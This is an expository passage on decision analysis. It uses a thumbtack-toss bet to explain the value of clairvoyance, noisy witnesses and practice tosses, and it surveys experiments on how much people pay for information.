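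Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. Each asset paid out in a different state, and people knew the probability of only one state. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average but varied a great deal between people. A model that allows for ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43 percent of them, while a model in which people treat the unknown states as having definite, equal probabilities better explained those of 45 percent. An instructor who asks a class of thirty what they would pay for the tack and for the coin will therefore probably find some students who would pay less for the tack and others who would not.

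## How much is it worth to know how the tack landed?

Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* explains how to put a price on information. Claude Shannon's theory of information measures a message by probabilities alone, so the result of a fifty-fifty toss carries one bit of information whether a penny or a fortune depends on it. Howard wanted a measure that also reflected what the information was worth to the person making the decision.

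Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the job will cost or how low its rivals will bid, and he asked what it should pay a clairvoyant to find out. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million. A risk-neutral company should then bid $1.25 million, for an average profit of $281,250. Learning its own cost first would add only about $10,400, while learning the lowest rival bid would add $281,250, doubling the profit. Learning both would add about $302,100, slightly more than the two separate amounts combined.

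### Turning the deal into a sure $100

The tack deal needs much less arithmetic. Once the classmate who looked under the cover has told the owner how the tack landed, the owner makes the matching call and collects $100. If the answer costs x, the owner ends up with 100 − x for certain. An owner who turns the answer down keeps a deal that is worth exactly their selling price, s. The most they should pay is therefore the x that makes 100 − x equal to s:

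value of clairvoyance = $100 − s.

This holds whatever the owner's risk attitude, because the selling price already reflects it.

In Poh's exercise, the owner won the auction with a bid of $45 and has a selling price of $75. Knowing how the tack landed is therefore worth $25, the $100 prize minus the selling price. It is easy to subtract the bid by mistake and get $55, but an owner who paid that much would keep only $45 of the prize and would have given up a deal they valued at $75.

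For a risk-neutral owner who assigns probability p to pin up, the deal is worth $100 times the larger of p and 1 − p, and knowing how the tack landed is worth $100 times the smaller. At p = 0.6, the answer is worth $40, because there is a 40% chance that the owner would otherwise make the wrong call. There is a 60% chance that it will only confirm the owner's call, but the owner has to agree on a price before finding out.

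| Probability of pin up | Value of the answer, risk-neutral owner | Value of the answer, risk-averse owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $62.01 |
| 0.6 | $40 | $52.31 |
| 0.7 | $30 | $41.57 |
| 0.9 | $10 | $15.86 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |

The risk-averse owner in the table has a risk tolerance of $100, which at p = 0.6 gives a selling price of $47.69. This owner would pay more than the risk-neutral one because the answer also removes the risk. Both would pay most at p = 0.5, where they have no reason to prefer either call. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) derives the more general result that, in a choice between two actions, any source of information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between them.

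### Answers that cannot change the call

Information is worth money only if some possible answer would make the person act differently. Suppose the deal paid only if the tack landed pin up, so the owner had no call to make, and nobody wanted to buy the deal. The owner might very much want to know how the tack landed, but knowing would not win them any more money.

Suppose a less reliable classmate caught only a glimpse of the tack and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever way it landed. Suppose also that the owner is risk-neutral with p = 0.6. The witness will correctly report "pin down" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and wrongly report it with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After hearing "pin down", the owner should give pin down a probability of 0.32/0.44, or 0.73, and switch calls. After hearing "pin up", the owner calls pin up as planned. Following the witness wins 80 percent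 of the time, which raises the value of the deal from $60 to $80, so the witness's report is worth $20.

If the witness is right 60 percent of the time, a correct "pin down" and a wrong one both have a probability of 0.24. An owner who hears "pin down" therefore considers the two outcomes equally likely and has no reason to switch from calling pin up, so this witness is worth nothing. A witness who is right only 20 percent of the time is worth $20, provided the owner knows this and calls the opposite of what the witness says.

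*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) gives the general rule, which goes back to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, that a small amount of information is almost always worth nothing because it rarely shifts anyone's beliefs enough to change their choice. The exception is a person who was already indifferent between the options. At p = 0.5, even a witness who is right 51 percent of the time is worth a dollar.

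The values of two witnesses don't add up. Two witnesses who are each right 80 percent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, are together worth $23.20 to the owner with p = 0.6, so the second adds only $3.20. Two independent witnesses who are each right 60 percent of the time are worth $4.80 together, although either alone is worth nothing, because the owner has good enough reason to switch only if both say "pin down".

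Knowing how the tack landed can also change whether a student buys the deal. Suppose it is still for sale at $70. A risk-neutral student with p = 0.6 values it at $60 and would not buy it. Knowing the answer, the student would buy it, call correctly and make $30, so clairvoyance is worth $30. If the price were $45, the student would buy the deal even without the answer, and the answer would be worth $40, as it is to an owner. The price affects what the answer is worth to this student, who has not yet paid it, but not what it is worth to Poh's owner.

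### What practice tosses are worth

The instructor could instead sell practice tosses, made in full view before the toss that counts. They give evidence about the tack's long-run fraction of pin-ups but don't reveal how that toss will land. For a risk-neutral student who starts out thinking all long-run fractions are equally likely, the deal is worth $50 without practice. After one practice toss, the updating rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next toss will land the same way. Calling that side raises the deal's value to $66.67, so the practice toss is worth $16.67.

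A second practice toss adds no value because neither result gives the student a reason to switch calls. If it matches the first, the student is surer of a call they were going to make anyway. If it doesn't, the probability returns to one half and the original call is as good as the other.

A third toss helps only if the first two differ, which happens a third of the time. It then raises the chance of a correct call from 1/2 to 3/5, a gain of $10. On average the gain is $3.33, which raises the deal's value to $70.

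| What the student learns before calling | Value of the deal | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $0 |
| One practice toss | $66.67 | $16.67 |
| Two practice tosses | $66.67 | $16.67 |
| Three practice tosses | $70 | $20 |
| Ten practice tosses | $72.73 | $22.73 |
| The exact long-run fraction | $75 | $25 |
| How this toss landed | $100 | $50 |

Even an endless series of practice tosses would be worth only $25. It would show the student which side the tack favours, and that side would come up three times in four on average, but the student still wouldn't know the result of the single toss.

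The second toss can still be worth buying if a third is available. A student who buys tosses one at a time can stop if the first two match and buy a third only if they differ. At $1 each, the second and third tosses would cost $2 if bought together in advance, but buying the third only when needed lowers the average cost to $1.33 for the same $3.33 gain. *Free Information Acquisition* makes the related point that the promise of free information later can lead people to acquire more now. If the instructor promised a free toss at the end, a student who had seen one toss would pay up to $3.33 for another before it.

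Practice tosses are worth more when the student suspects a strong bias. With Heckerman's tack, which may come from a magic shop, seeing one toss land pin up raises the probability that the next will too from 0.5 to 0.851, so a single practice toss is worth $35.10. If the student is certain that a coin is fair, practice tosses are worth nothing, but the clairvoyant's answer about the next toss is still worth $50.

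Bland (2026), in *Should I pay for more information?*, works through a similar problem in which the person can decline the bet. A coin of unknown bias has landed heads once and tails once. A bet on the next flip wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails, and for $1 the person can see more flips before deciding. A risk-neutral person should pay if the dollar buys about ten flips or more. Somewhat risk-averse people gain even more from seeing the flips, but the most risk-averse should not pay for them.

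A long run of heads could persuade even the most risk-averse people to take the bet, so Bland slightly overstates the case in saying they would refuse whatever the extra flips showed. But to someone with a risk tolerance of $12.50, even learning the coin's exact long-run fraction of heads would be worth only about 83 cents. The owner of the tack deal, by contrast, already bears the risk, and a cautious owner will pay to be rid of it.

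### A ceiling on the price of any test

No test can be worth more than clairvoyance about the result. Suppose the owner in Poh's exercise, whose selling price is $75, pays $30 for a test of the tack. Even if the test leads to a correct call, the owner keeps only $70 of the prize, which is less than the deal was worth without the test. The same is true of any test that costs more than $25, however accurate it is and however the owner feels about risk.

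The value of clairvoyance is a useful ceiling on what any test is worth because it is easy to work out. The analyst needs only the selling price and the prize, whereas pricing a real test also requires knowing how often it errs in each direction and what the owner would do after each result. If somebody offers to scan the tack for $60 and clairvoyance is worth $40, the owner can refuse without asking how good the scanner is.

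### Delay and rivals

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a person's expected payoff, since they can always ignore it. The proof assumes that getting the information changes nothing except what that person knows.

Waiting for an answer can break this assumption. Suppose the bell has a 10 percent chance of ringing while the owner waits, and the instructor will cancel the bet if it does. For the risk-neutral owner with p = 0.6, the clairvoyant's answer now raises the value of the deal from $60 to $90, so it is worth $30 instead of $40. Waiting for the witness who is right 60 percent of the time would reduce the value of the deal from $60 to $54, even if the witness charged nothing.

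Rivals can also make information harmful. Suppose a risk-neutral student gives pin up a probability of 0.7 and the highest rival bidder values the deal at $60. In an open auction, the student wins at about $60 and gains $10 on average. If only the student hears how the tack landed before the bidding, the gain rises to $40. If the classmate tells the whole room, everybody will bid up to $100 and the gain disappears. The student should be willing to pay up to $10 to keep the classmate quiet.

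Other people's learning can also make information more valuable. In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, Artemov and Pan (2026) gave each participant a place in a queue for two schools. School A had a single seat, worth 30 Australian dollars. School B had room for everyone and was worth either 40 or 10 dollars to each participant, with equal probability. Participants could pay to learn their own value for B before choosing.

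Knowing how the tack landed is worth $5 to the first person in line, because half the time they learn that B is worth $10 more than A. The second person has a choice only if the first takes B, and a sensible first chooser who doesn't know how the tack landed will always take A. The information is therefore worth $2.50 to the second person if the first also has it, and nothing otherwise.

### What people pay in practice

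Artemov and Pan asked 180 participants what they would pay to learn their value for B. On average they offered less than they should have in theory, though in one of the three versions of the experiment the shortfall was only borderline significant. About 17 percent offered money even when they had no chance of getting into A and so had no choice to make. These people also tended to offer more, and to be further from the right amount, when the information was useful.

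Results from earlier experiments differ on whether people buy too much information or too little. Artemov and Pan cite several in which people bought too much, and others in which they bought too much when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap. Their own participants bought too much in the first practice rounds and less as they gained experience, so differences in training may explain some of the mixed results. Students who make the tack bet only once don't get that practice.

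Hiring decisions give a clearer case of buying too little information. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) paid people to judge whether candidates had passed a certain mark on a test. People could buy up to five imperfect clues about a candidate's performance, at 5 cents each. Someone who used probability correctly would always have bought at least three. The median purchase was two clues, and in nearly a quarter of cases people bought none. They misjudged 25 percent of candidates, compared with 16 percent for people who had to look at all five clues.

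People may misprice a witness's report because they misjudge how much it should change their beliefs. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An owner with p = 0.6 who follows a witness who is right 55 percent of the time will win 55 percent of the time instead of 60, which lowers the owner's average winnings by $5 even if the advice is free.

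Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that people undervalue high-quality information and particularly like information that may make them certain. Suppose a classmate has an even chance of having seen the tack clearly, and otherwise admits to having seen nothing. To a risk-neutral owner with p = 0.6, this classmate's report is worth $20, the same as that of the witness who is right 80 percent of the time. If Ambuehl and Li are right, many students would pay more for the classmate's report than for the witness's. According to *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), a 2016 study by Hoffman found that business people also made mistakes, both overvaluing and undervaluing information about what websites were worth.

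Some people will accept pain to get information they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early if they accepted pain, though they could not influence the result. Stronger pain deterred some of them, but they still accepted high pain in nearly half of the trials. Someone who owned a deal that paid only if the tack landed pin up might likewise pay something to end the suspense.

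Other people avoid answers that could help them. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites research showing that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Investors check their portfolios less often after bad results than after good ones, which is known as the ostrich effect. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) shows that a similar pattern can be the best policy when checking is costly, so it isn't necessarily a sign of denial.

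Howard's method can allow for dread and curiosity by counting them among the owner's gains and losses. An owner who would pay $5 to avoid hearing bad news should subtract $5 from the value of an answer in the cases where the news is bad. But then the price of the answer is no longer just $100 minus the selling price, and the analyst has to ask how the owner would feel about knowing.
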